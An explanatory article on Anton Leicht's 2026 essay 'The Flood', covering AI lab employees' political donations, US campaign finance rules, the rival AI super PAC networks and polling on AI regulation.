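# Anton Leicht's "The Flood" and the political money of AI lab employees

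## Who wrote the essay, and how money enters American politics

Anton Leicht's *The Flood* is an essay about political donations and AI policy in the United States. Leicht, who studies the politics of AI, published it in July 2026 in the newsletter Threading the Needle. Leicht claims that employees of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, will soon be rich enough to change American AI policy for the better. But their money will do little good, Leicht argues, while only a handful of like-minded groups can spend it. Leicht proposes having many separate groups with different politics instead.

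The essay came out no later than July 17, when the newsletter Transformer quoted it among the week's arguments in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

The essay drew interest partly because of its timing. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two frontier labs most relevant here, were both preparing to list their shares, which would let employees turn stock into money they could give away. On July 9, staff from Anthropic and from the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, attended an event in San Francisco called "What should we do with all this money?" The host was a magazine funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, relayed the story from The Washington Post and told readers to expect the newly rich employees in Washington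 too. Within days, federal filings showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million to a committee that supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

### Anton Leicht

Leicht is a visiting scholar in the technology and international affairs program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. According to his Carnegie staff profile, *Anton Leicht*, he researches the political economy of AI and is particularly interested in "AI middle powers", countries that matter in AI without leading it. Before Carnegie he worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU. He holds a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics and has submitted a doctoral dissertation at Bayreuth on democratic oversight of AI agents.

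Leicht is well known among people who work on AI safety, and he often disagrees with them. In February 2025 he published an essay arguing that safety advocates were still following a political playbook from 2023 that no longer worked. It drew at least one sympathetic response, *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*. In the first half of 2026, Leicht's *Threading the Needle* ran a piece against pausing AI development ("bad policy and worse politics") and, two weeks later, one looking for a better case for speeding it up. He has also appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism.

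He had also taken a side in one of the disputes *The Flood* discusses. In June 2026 two members of the House presented a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal safety rules for frontier labs and in exchange preempt, or override, many state laws on AI development. Leicht had publicly argued for the draft, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* records, while leading safety groups fought it. He says in the essay that he liked the draft and that this gives him "some bias".

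### Four ways to give

Federal law treats political gifts differently depending on who receives them. The tightest limits apply to hard money, meaning gifts to a candidate's own campaign. In the 2026 elections, one person may give a candidate $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor can give one candidate at most $7,000 over a whole race, the figure that Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* uses in a primer on the subject. The cap applies to each candidate separately, so a wealthy donor may give the maximum to dozens of them. Campaigns prize these gifts, though the sums are small, because the candidate decides how to spend the money. Close to an election, broadcasters must also sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rate, a discount that outside groups do not get. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret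 weapon in the midterms* argues for these gifts because they can do things for a campaign that outside money cannot.

Anyone who wants to spend more than $7,000 supporting a candidate has to spend it independently of the campaign, usually through a super PAC (PAC stands for political action committee). Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations and unions spend independently on election messages. The majority reasoned that money a candidate does not control cannot corrupt that candidate. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court extended this reasoning to gifts, ruling that Congress may not cap donations to groups that only spend independently. A super PAC can therefore accept any sum from an American citizen or company and spend all of it on ads for or against a candidate.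 It may not give money to the candidate or plan its ads with the campaign, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Amodei's $1 million, which went to a super PAC, was more than 140 times what he could have given to any one candidate.

Donors who prefer to stay out of those reports can use a 501(c)(4), an advocacy nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may lobby freely and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main business. According to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, such a nonprofit can run an ad that attacks a named candidate's record on AI. If the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group need only tell the tax authorities each year how much it raised in total, without naming its donors. It can also give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the giver, so the nonprofit's own donors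 remain unknown.

Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), an ordinary charity, from their taxable income, but not gifts to a 501(c)(4). A charity may publish research, educate the public and do a little lobbying, but it may not take any part in election campaigns. A lab employee can therefore deduct a gift that pays for a study of AI risk, but not one that helps to unseat a senator.

### Leading the Future and Public First

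Most big super PACs used to work to elect one party's candidates and cared little what those candidates thought about any one industry. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main exception was AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, until the cryptocurrency industry copied its single-issue approach. The industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and backed friendly candidates in both parties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). A major crypto bill later became law.

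In August 2025 a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future on the same model. According to Citation Needed, a project of the independent researcher Molly White that tracks technology money in elections, the two operations share a strategist. Leading the Future's two heads come from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto worked for Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and, as Fortune (2025) reported, runs a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Nearly all the money the lead committee reported for 2025 came from four donors who gave $12.5 million each: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; his wife; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI.

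Public First began later in 2025 as a direct response. Its founders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Carson has also been president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Leicht calls "the premier safety advocacy group". That organization and the Public First network are the core of the established safety groups, the few groups that led AI safety politics in mid-2026. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. The company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

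| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, Josh Vlasto | Brad Carson, Chris Stewart |
| Main known funders | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
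| Total raised, by its own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Raised by its three super PACs, as of early July 2026 (Citation Needed) | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |

The two networks contain similar organizations, but money moves through them in opposite directions. At Leading the Future, the super PAC is at the top. It collects and reports the large gifts, then passes some of the money down to its party arms and its nonprofit. At Public First, the parent is the nonprofit, Public First Action, which passes money to the super PACs. By early July, its three super PACs had spent $20.8 million, more than twice what Citation Needed credits them with raising. Transfers from the nonprofit probably account for most of the difference. Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from it between April and June, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super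 PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

The public can therefore trace much less of the safety side's money than of the industry's. Carson told CNBC that Public First Action has donors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but the group would not name them when Transformer asked, according to its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Leading the Future's $125 million is also much more than its super PACs have reported. The rest may be held by its nonprofit or include pledges that donors had not yet paid.

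A spokesman for Public First Action told CNBC that the group may use Anthropic's $20 million only to educate the public about AI policy, and not for political purposes. This condition matters less if the group would have run educational campaigns anyway, because Anthropic's gift would then have freed other donors' money for elections.

The two networks are closer on policy than their ads suggest. Both accept some rules for AI and want protections for children. They differ most over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework instead of varying state rules. Vlasto denies that it opposes state laws as such, and points to its support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson accepts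 that preemption would be natural if Congress first passed comprehensive legislation.

Another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, had just started up when Leicht was writing and held less than $400,000. Democratic organizers founded it with backing from tech workers. Leading the Future had trouble with its donors soon afterwards. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. The investor Ron Conway, another early backer, said through an aide that he regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found no new donations to the lead committee in the third quarter.

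### Federal AI policy in July 2026

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and the White House was governing through executive orders and letters. In December 2025 President Trump had signed an executive order in favor of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It told officials to draft legislation to replace what the administration saw as a patchwork of state rules, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Two attempts in Congress to restrain state AI laws had already failed that year. The administration changed its approach in June 2026, when it issued an executive order for a voluntary framework on frontier models and applied export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to a model already on sale. Saunders, in *The Week Washington Found the Off-Switch on Mythos and Fable*, reports that a letter from the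 Commerce Secretary reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday evening, and that within hours the company had switched off its two most capable models for every customer. The government lifted the controls around the start of July, while a new OpenAI model remained under some form of restriction. Evans (2026), in *5 July 2026*, complained of "no due process or repeatability". Paul Lekas, a lobbyist for software companies, told Guggenheim that the country still had no established system for evaluating models before release. The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, Senate talks with the White House had faltered, and many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait for the next Congress, in which they expected to control the House.

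## Leicht's case for many separate AI safety groups

Leicht begins *The Flood* with the disorder in Washington, calling federal AI policy "erratic". He thinks the solution is a more serious executive and a more ambitious Congress, and that political donations could help bring about both. Most of the essay explains why he thinks the coming donations probably won't.

The title refers to the Nile's yearly flood, which fed Egypt when farmers had dug channels to lead the water to their fields but could drown the crops otherwise. Leicht compares the flood to the money of newly rich lab employees, and the channels to organizations that know how to spend it.

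### The argument step by step

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Employees of frontier labs will soon be very rich, and many of them want the US government to handle AI better.
2. Political money could help the presidential candidates of 2028, and a divided Congress, to take AI safety seriously.
3. Only a few organizations in Washington can take in that much money and use it.
4. Those organizations have all made the same bet about how to win.
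5. When a lot of money backs one visible bet, opponents organize against it and much of the money goes to waste.
6. Donors and philanthropies should therefore build many independent groups, with different politics, before the money arrives.

Some of these claims are factual. Lab employees will be rich if the share sales go ahead near the expected prices, which anyone will be able to check within a year or so. Anyone can also count the groups that have a super PAC, a lobbying arm and experienced staff, though people may disagree about which are good enough to matter. The established groups have stated their positions in public. What the employees want is less clear. Leicht seems to rely on his own conversations with prospective donors, and he cites no survey.

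The claim that concentrated money provokes opposition is also factual, but it is a causal claim, and Leicht supports it with a few episodes from a single election cycle. The claim that donations could improve AI policy is largely a judgment. It depends on which policies one considers better and on how much politicians change their minds when donors take an interest.

Even if all of this is true, the conclusion follows only if the new groups are ready in time and opponents see them as separate, rather than as new names for the old ones.

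Leicht mainly wants money to pay for work that comes before election advertising, such as helping presidential hopefuls find policies on AI risk and a way of talking about them. He fears that without this work, the 2028 primaries will pull both parties toward crude populism about AI. He also thinks badly spent money can do harm, because the industry's heavy spending had already led some candidates to avoid the subject. If donors find only a few groups to fund, he expects them either to give those groups more than they can use well or to give nothing.

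### The bet of the established groups

Leicht infers the bet from how safety groups reacted to the Great American AI Act, which trades federal safety rules for preemption. He thinks the groups had made two decisions.

One strategy was to wait. States keep passing AI laws and the public is growing more concerned, so the groups expect a better federal deal later and try to defeat any deal that comes too early. The other strategy was to keep the alliance, including unions, child-safety groups and populists of the left and right, that had defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Such an alliance is very good at blocking things, but its members agree on little else. Leicht believes most of them would never trade away state laws for rules that cover only the most capable models. Even a safety group that came to like such a trade would have trouble accepting it without losing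 its allies.

Leicht says neither decision is unreasonable, because every political group has to place bets and one super PAC cannot place all of them. He objects that nobody else is placing different ones. He also thinks the problem reinforces itself. When Anthropic looked for a group to fund, few established nonprofits were run by credible political operatives. The group that gets such a gift becomes better connected and builds a track record, which makes it the natural choice for the next donor.

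Leicht doubts that the draft would have passed anyway, but he worries about the lesson other members of Congress will take from the ads that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors. A legislator who cares a great deal about frontier risks but disagrees with the safety groups about copyright or privacy may now decide to keep quiet.

If the whole field stays with this bet, Leicht sees three ways for it to fail:

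- The groups may be wrong to rely on state laws and refuse to bargain with them, for instance if a better federal offer never comes.
- Politicians or voters may reject the left-of-center coalition.
- Opponents may stir up a backlash against a cause that looks like the project of one small subculture.

If one group used this strategy, it would only be taking a risk, but when all the large groups share it, one failure could leave no organization that the other side will talk to.

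### Why Leicht would spread the money

Leicht's case for diversification begins with "fidelity", his word for how closely the results of a donation match what the donor believed in. Donors in earlier waves of political giving could pick candidates who already held their views, but many lab employees hold views that no candidate or operative in Washington represents. They then fund the candidate whose views are closest, who has to push the closest available bill, and some fidelity is lost at each stage.

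Leicht reports that the donors disagree about almost everything except the importance of AI. Some want labs to keep their most capable models mostly inside the company, while others think the only safe course is to release them step by step in public view. Some would nationalize the labs, and others want the government to recognize them as responsible stewards. One camp treats mass unemployment as the central political danger, while another thinks labor policy distracts from technical safety. A donor who cares about safety but is on the losing side of these questions may dislike the current safety coalition enough to give nothing.

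Politicians differ just as much, so Leicht wants a separate group making the case in each political camp. A Republican outside the party mainstream might listen to a donor who worries about AI, he writes, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes the tech industry might accept a narrow rule for frontier models but refuse to be seen with groups that favor regulation in general. A left-wing populist might be eager to talk about AI's dangers but would avoid groups tied to the labs. Leicht expects a divided government after the midterms, and an AI bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, so members from very different states would each have to justify it to their own voters.

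Such groups would sometimes fight each other, and Leicht welcomes that because nobody has yet found the best safety policy or the best way to argue for it. He would rather see them argue in Congress than all agree on ideas that none of them is sure about.

His remaining argument concerns counterspending, money that one side spends because the other did. When there are two main networks, each wants to show that its spending works, so an endorsement by one gives the other a reason to attack, and both end up buying ads in the same districts. The attacker does not have to spend as much. In the New York House primary that Leicht uses as his example, Bores, the safety side's candidate, lost even though Fortune (2026) counted $19 million supporting him and only $8 million from Leading the Future opposing him. According to Axios, Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after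 sending $10 million to each of its two party arms, so it could afford several more such fights.

Leicht thinks that the harder one side pushes, the harder the system pushes back, an effect he calls homeostasis, a term from biology. He believes opponents can push back easily because "AI safety" is concentrated in a few similar organizations with a recognizable style. It would be much harder to push back against Emil Michael at the Pentagon or Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who are both hawkish on AI security and unlikely to be mistaken for effective altruists.

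This argument depends on opponents looking at the groups rather than at where their donors work. The donor lists that super PACs file usually include each donor's employer, so an opponent could ignore the names of twenty new committees and add up what Anthropic's staff had given to all of them. Critics like to draw safety funding as an octopus with an arm in every organization. Leicht's partial answer is that he thinks this picture will convince fewer people if the organizations disagree in public. But that works only if outsiders can see who is paying for what, because twenty groups that all kept their donors secret would look more like an octopus than two do. At Public First, outsiders mostly cannot see this, and Transformer objects because disclosure is how the public learns who influences elections.

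### Getting politicians to care, and getting them elected

Leicht takes seriously the case for putting all the money behind one plan. By his account, supporters of this approach say that Democrats will be the ones to regulate technology, and that no Democrat can win against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. They conclude that a donor should either join the existing coalition or buy mosquito nets for poor countries, a favorite cause of effective altruists.

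Leicht replies that this overestimates what each additional dollar achieves. He describes two thresholds: "get them to care, and get them elected." A group reaches the first when it has found a message that suits a politician, and the politician has enough reason to stick to it when the industry starts spending. The same proposal, such as checks on AI companies by outside experts, might appeal to one politician as toughness on national security and to another as toughness on big tech. Leicht thinks any decently funded group can reach the first threshold with a presidential candidate and a handful of lawmakers.

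After that, more money mostly goes into winning elections, where he thinks it does little because opponents also spend and voters care about many other things. He points out that safety advocates themselves predicted that Leading the Future would fail because, once the public cares about AI, the merits of a position matter more than the money behind it. If they are right, the same applies to their own spending. He therefore wants advocates to get politicians in every camp to care about AI safety before spending heavily to elect any of them.

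The disagreement depends on how much a plan's chance of success falls when it gets less money. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one well-funded plan has a 30 percent chance of success. Three independent plans with the same chance would give a 66 percent chance that at least one works. But the three plans have to share the money. If that cuts each plan's chance to 10 percent, the chance that at least one works is only 27 percent, slightly worse than with a single plan. The break-even point is about 11 percent, so splitting the money is better if a group that gets a third of the funds keeps a little more than a third of its chance of success. Leicht's claim that the early money does most of the good implies that a group would keep much more than that.

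The example also assumes that one success is enough. This fits Leicht's wish to hedge, since a single group with good access to the next president might matter a great deal. It fits a Senate vote less well, because advocates might have to win over several camps at once to reach 60 votes, and one weak group could then cause the bill to fail.

His two thresholds may also be harder to separate than he suggests. A politician who watches a super PAC end a colleague's career has good reason not to care about AI, at least in public. Leicht mentions that operatives defended the spending in New York by arguing that, if nobody had answered the attack, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation for being able to kill campaigns, as Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, had. If they are right, some of the money that fails to elect one candidate still makes it safer for other politicians to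 speak up.

### What Leicht asks of donors and funders

A political group needs a reputation before it can spend large sums without arousing suspicion. Leicht names three things that build one: some years in Washington, including a record of earlier spending; senior operatives whom people there already trust; and time spent testing messages in polls. Groups therefore have to start on all three before the employees have sold their shares. He thinks a fund that merely pools donations, or a service that advises donors, would produce hasty coalitions that break up in the first serious fight.

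Leicht asks future donors to say now what they would fund. He compares this to an advance market commitment, in which buyers promise to purchase a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has made it. A few like-minded donors could send friends who know politics a list of the five things they care about. Leicht says donors should not assume that experts already have a plan and only need money.

Established philanthropies already have money, so they can look for founders, give new groups their first grants and pay for early polling. Leicht warns that otherwise grifters will turn up to serve rich donors they see as "gullible nerds".

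Good operatives are scarce, and Leicht says that donors can often persuade them on policy but cannot direct their tactics. He adds that operatives may be right to insist on this. Funders who want trusted people therefore have to give up some control. This is probably the hardest part of his advice to follow, because he has just encouraged donors who feel strongly about AI to seek an exact match for their views, and they would have to pay for campaigns that they would have run differently.

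Leicht also asks the safety movement to be friendlier to people who share its main concern but not its other opinions. He says insiders currently tend to warn each other about such people. He thinks most newcomers bring in more money and attention than they take from existing groups.

Leicht declines to recommend particular organizations. He tells readers who believe in pausing AI development to fund groups that call for it, although he has argued at length against a pause. He himself prefers a technocratic "friends of the future" PAC. He says some people have already begun the kind of work he describes, and he offers the essay as support for them.

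### The objection that the plan is undemocratic

Leicht expects some readers to object that it is elitist to care whether rich engineers get the policies they want. He answers that matching donors' tastes has no value in itself. He argues that the money and a backlash against it are coming regardless, so the only thing left to decide is how the money spreads. If only a few politicians take it, their rivals gain by attacking them for it, but nobody has much reason to lead the attack if politicians everywhere take it. He writes that he would have liked to work on campaign finance reform in another life, but that *Citizens United* is still the law.

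In the first part of this reply, Leicht treats the amount of money as fixed, yet elsewhere in the essay he says that some employees would hold back unless new groups appear that suit them. His plan would bring those donors in, so he is partly responsible for the size of the flood, and "it is coming anyway" does not excuse the money his plan would add.

A backlash might also find leaders. A populist who refuses money from AI employees stands out more as more of their colleagues accept it. Leicht himself gives the example of a left-wing politician who shuns anyone with links to the labs. A new group could adopt that politician's language and opinions, but its money would still come from people who got rich at a lab.

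Leicht had answered a related worry three months earlier, in his late April 2026 essay *Seductive Salience*. He argued for keeping complicated safety questions out of public debate for a while, and conceded that this delays the public's say. He defended the delay by saying that elected representatives may first try to solve a problem, and voters can then judge them on the result. This is a better argument than inevitability because it leaves the final judgment to voters. But it applies much more to officials than to the donors who pay to influence them.

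### How his view developed

Leicht's idea of many groups predates both the lab money and Public First. In February 2025, he argued in "AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This" that safety advocates had no way to make politicians put their issue first. Voters favored regulation in polls but did not vote on it, neither party had made AI safety part of its platform, and the advocates' demands were too costly for Congress to pass quietly. A week later he published a follow-up, "Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch", and suggested in its subtitle that a more varied field could take more chances and would be less vulnerable.

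In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht opposed attempts to organize a mass movement because he thought other causes would take it over and its excesses would discredit the experts. He preferred a mix of small organizations, each representing a specific constituency, and cited the youth group Encode as a model. He also reported that Trump administration officials were tracking where safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to the big funders. In *The Flood*, he applies the same reasoning to super PACs.

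The urgency comes from Leicht's January essay, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026). In it he predicted deadlock until the midterms, then a short period in early 2027 when Congress might pass an AI law, and then, from around late 2027, a presidential primary season in which candidates would rather campaign on AI than settle it. To have any effect on the law, new groups would have to be working by the start of the early 2027 period. He also expected Bores to lose, simply because the field was crowded.

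Leicht gave the industry's side much the same advice in the spring. In *Failing the Future*, he told people who want faster AI development that Leading the Future was wasting money in contested races and turning its targets into martyrs. He advised them to fund separate, more moderate groups and warned that lab employees sympathetic to safety would start spending heavily once their companies had gone public. Because he recommends diversification to both sides, his case rests on more than a dislike of how the safety groups behaved over one bill.

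*Seductive Salience* is harder to reconcile with Leicht's case for many groups. He argued there that once an AI issue becomes prominent, the outcome depends on the general public mood, and that policies needing precision do better with little public attention. He suggested that donors on both sides might coordinate their spending to keep politicians from raising such issues too early. Many groups competing for donors would find this difficult, since each has to get noticed. The two essays are compatible if the new groups mostly write policy and talk to politicians in private, but they conflict if the groups start buying television ads, as most super PACs do.

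In August 2026 Jordan Schneider interviewed Leicht for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about technology and policy. Leicht expected the midterms to be fairly quiet on AI because many politicians were still avoiding the subject. He thought they would study the polls and the effects of the spending afterwards, then feel they had to act in 2027. But he doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major issue with voters. He said few accidents would be frightening enough to change voters' minds without already being catastrophes. This did not worry him much, since much useful safety policy needs only well-informed officials. He named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles as two who were already closely involved.

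Leicht had written in *The Flood* that AI safety was bound to become a mainstream concern, and gave this as a reason not to confine it to a few groups. The two statements are compatible if he meant mainstream among politicians. Still, if a few worried officials can achieve much of what is needed, a PAC in every camp is less necessary, at least for measures that don't require a vote in Congress.

### What "safety" would mean to twenty different groups

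Leicht hopes that with enough separate groups, members of Congress can argue about the rest of an AI bill "while the safety part remains intact". That assumes the groups agree on what the safety part is, but according to his own account of the donors, they do not. A law that kept the most capable models inside the labs would please one donor and alarm another, who believes the most dangerous models are those that nobody outside the labs can examine. If both donors fund groups that use the word "safety", a senator can vote for either policy, or for a weak compromise, and find a safety group to praise the vote.

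In his essay against a mass movement, Leicht warned that when people ask only for "safety" in general, politicians can satisfy them with rules that do little about the actual dangers. A small group with definite demands avoids this problem, but it may return when twenty such groups make different demands under one name.

He would probably answer that agreement now would be premature, and that competition will show which ideas are best. But competition rewards whatever the competitors can measure. In the same 2025 essay, he pointed out that road safety campaigners can count deaths and adjust their demands, while nobody can observe whether the risk from AI has gone down. AI safety groups can observe donations, poll results and politicians' interest, but a proposal might do well on all of these without reducing the risk.

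In February 2025 Leicht wrote that renaming AI safety "AI security" would not win over Republicans, who would quickly notice the same people asking for the same things. To win them over, advocates would have to give up some of their demands. A group that speaks to the populist right therefore needs a different program as well as different language. Such groups would be independent, as Leicht wants, but they would also be less likely to support the same clause in the same bill.

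Fidelity to donors' views can also conflict with political reach. If few of the donors were conservatives, a system that followed their views closely would give little to conservative groups, even though a Senate majority may depend most on those groups. Somebody would then have to fund groups whose politics they do not share, which is closer to what an ordinary philanthropy does than to what Leicht asks of individual donors.

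The larger problem is that a group that does exactly what its donors want will also repeat their mistakes. The best defense of following donors so closely is that they disagree widely enough that some of them are probably right, so it is safer to have groups working on several of their ideas than on one. This holds only if the donors' errors are independent. Lab employees work at a few companies, mostly in one city, and own shares whose value depends on how the government treats those companies. If these shared circumstances lead them into error, most of them may be wrong in the same direction, however many groups they fund.

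## The case for concentrating the money in a few strong groups

People who favor a few strong safety groups made their arguments independently of *The Flood*, and mostly before it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described a model for safety donors in the autumn of 2025. Within days of the first reports about the new network, Daniel Eth explained why it could succeed in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Carson has made his case in interviews and press releases. None of them compares one big group with twenty small ones, so their arguments only partly answer Leicht's question.

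### A threat that politicians believe

Members of Congress can ignore most single-issue groups, but Alexander explains how AIPAC became an exception. Most PACs, he writes, give money to incumbents who are sure to win and to both sides in close races. In return, politicians take their calls first and listen longest. AIPAC also spends money to defeat politicians. If an obscure member from Missouri turns against Israel, it may spend $10 million supporting the opponent. Everyone in Congress knows this, so the threat is usually enough to keep members from opposing Israel. AIPAC raised $87 million in 2024, while the real estate group that usually comes second raised $20 million.

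The other half of the model is hard money, which is difficult to collect because each donor can give at most $7,000. Many of Bernie Sanders's supporters sent $25, which is 1/280 of the cap. The ideal donors are therefore fairly numerous, fairly rich and very committed to one subject. Alexander thinks AIPAC's donors fit this description and that effective altruists could too.

Five hundred donors who each give one candidate the full $7,000 provide $3.5 million, enough to matter in most House races. Half of each gift is reserved for the general election, so in a safe seat, where the primary decides the winner, the useful sum is $1.75 million. If the same donors each gave the maximum to ten candidates, they would give $70,000 each and $35 million in total. Few people can give that much, but an employee with several million dollars in stock could. In early 2026 the safety side was far from having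 500 such donors. Figures in Transformer's article on hard money imply that about 70 Anthropic employees had given to campaigns by the end of March.

Donors giving hard money need coordination more than they need a large organization. Their gifts go straight to the candidates, but somebody has to circulate a list of names. If the 500 donors split evenly among five lists with one candidate each, every candidate gets only $700,000. That is a drawback of Leicht's advice that donors follow their own views. But a rich donor who has reached the limit with one candidate can still give to the others, so concentrating the money conflicts with that advice only if donors refuse to fund people they partly disagree with.

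Threatening to defeat a politician takes more money, and the threat has to be believable. Fairshake spent $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, a critic of crypto who was running for the Senate in California. The ads mostly accused her of mistreating her staff and did not mention crypto. She came third. Alexander admits nobody can prove the ads caused her defeat, but other politicians took the warning. Leading the Future copied the method and had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races by June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A group with $2 million could not promise to protect candidates in that many places.

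Carson makes that promise on behalf of Public First. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," he said in a release quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Politicians have to believe that the money will still be there at the next election, and that is easier to believe if the group has kept its word before. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that the network first supported two Republican senators. One was Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat a ban on state AI laws the year before. Still, Public First has less to spend on elections than its $80 million suggests, because it is not allowed to use Anthropic's $20 million for them.

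Eth argues that Public First doesn't need to match the industry's spending. The first ads in a primary make a candidate known, while later ones try to persuade voters who already know the candidate, so the side with less money gets more for each dollar. He also thinks politicians had always assumed the AI industry could spend heavily but didn't expect serious money on the safety side. If the industry spent $100 million and Public First spent $50 million, he expects politicians would be struck by how much the safety side had raised.

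Leicht instead concludes from diminishing returns that a donor can achieve more by giving a new group its first million dollars than by giving Public First its eightieth. Eth ends by suggesting that Public First might match the industry dollar for dollar, which by his own argument is an expensive way to gain influence. Leicht concedes that a group needs a record before politicians trust it, but Fortune's finding that AI money had bought very little across 35 elections weakens any strategy that depends on politicians' fear.

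### Public opinion and time

In Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), Carson said that growing concern among voters, especially about jobs and children's safety, would eventually push Congress to regulate AI. If he is right, safety groups should stop bad laws now and expect better ones later. Eth explains that large donations would speed this up because politicians face a hard choice when voters are on one side and all the big donors are on the other. Once there are big donors on both sides, it is safer to go with the voters. He adds that a public fight between two super PACs draws attention to AI, so more people will base their votes on it.

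Polls leave little doubt that most voters want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a University of Southern California survey described in Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) asked only whether people want more regulation. Other pollsters, such as Gallup, mention a cost. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, made voters choose between alternatives, while Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about specific rules.

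| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025, national sample of adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% speed |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
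| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Standards or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Verasight | July 2026, 1,690 adults | Require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | 89% support |
| Navigator Research | October 2026, national sample | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Millman | October 2026, 2,980 adults | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% too little |

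The questions that offer a choice are better evidence, because people readily support a sensible-sounding rule when nobody mentions a drawback. Gallup mentioned a drawback, and 79 percent of Republicans still preferred to keep the rules.

It is less clear that time helps. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Attitudes toward AI can also improve, as they did for two years before cooling in 2026, according to a separate survey by Gallup and Bentley University.

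But many more people now think the subject is urgent. In December 2025 only 7 percent of Navigator Research's respondents put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. The share rose to 11 percent in August 2026 and 21 percent in early October, level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation at 61 percent. This rise, most of which came after Leicht published *The Flood*, is the best evidence that the established groups were right to wait.

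The concern may not lead to laws about frontier models. When Navigator asked people for their top two worries, 44 percent chose safety and security, but that answer covered scams and cyberattacks as well as AI threatening humanity. Another 35 percent chose economic harms such as job losses. Congress could satisfy many of these voters by passing laws against scams and doing nothing about the most capable models. Carson thinks the problems are connected. He told Roll Call that harms such as students relying too much on chatbots weaken the institutions that would later have to deal with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. He may be right, but a law that protects students could still place no limits on what the labs build.

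Voters do not seem to prefer state laws to federal ones, either. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. The public would therefore support a safety group in defending state laws, but might not support it in refusing a good federal offer.

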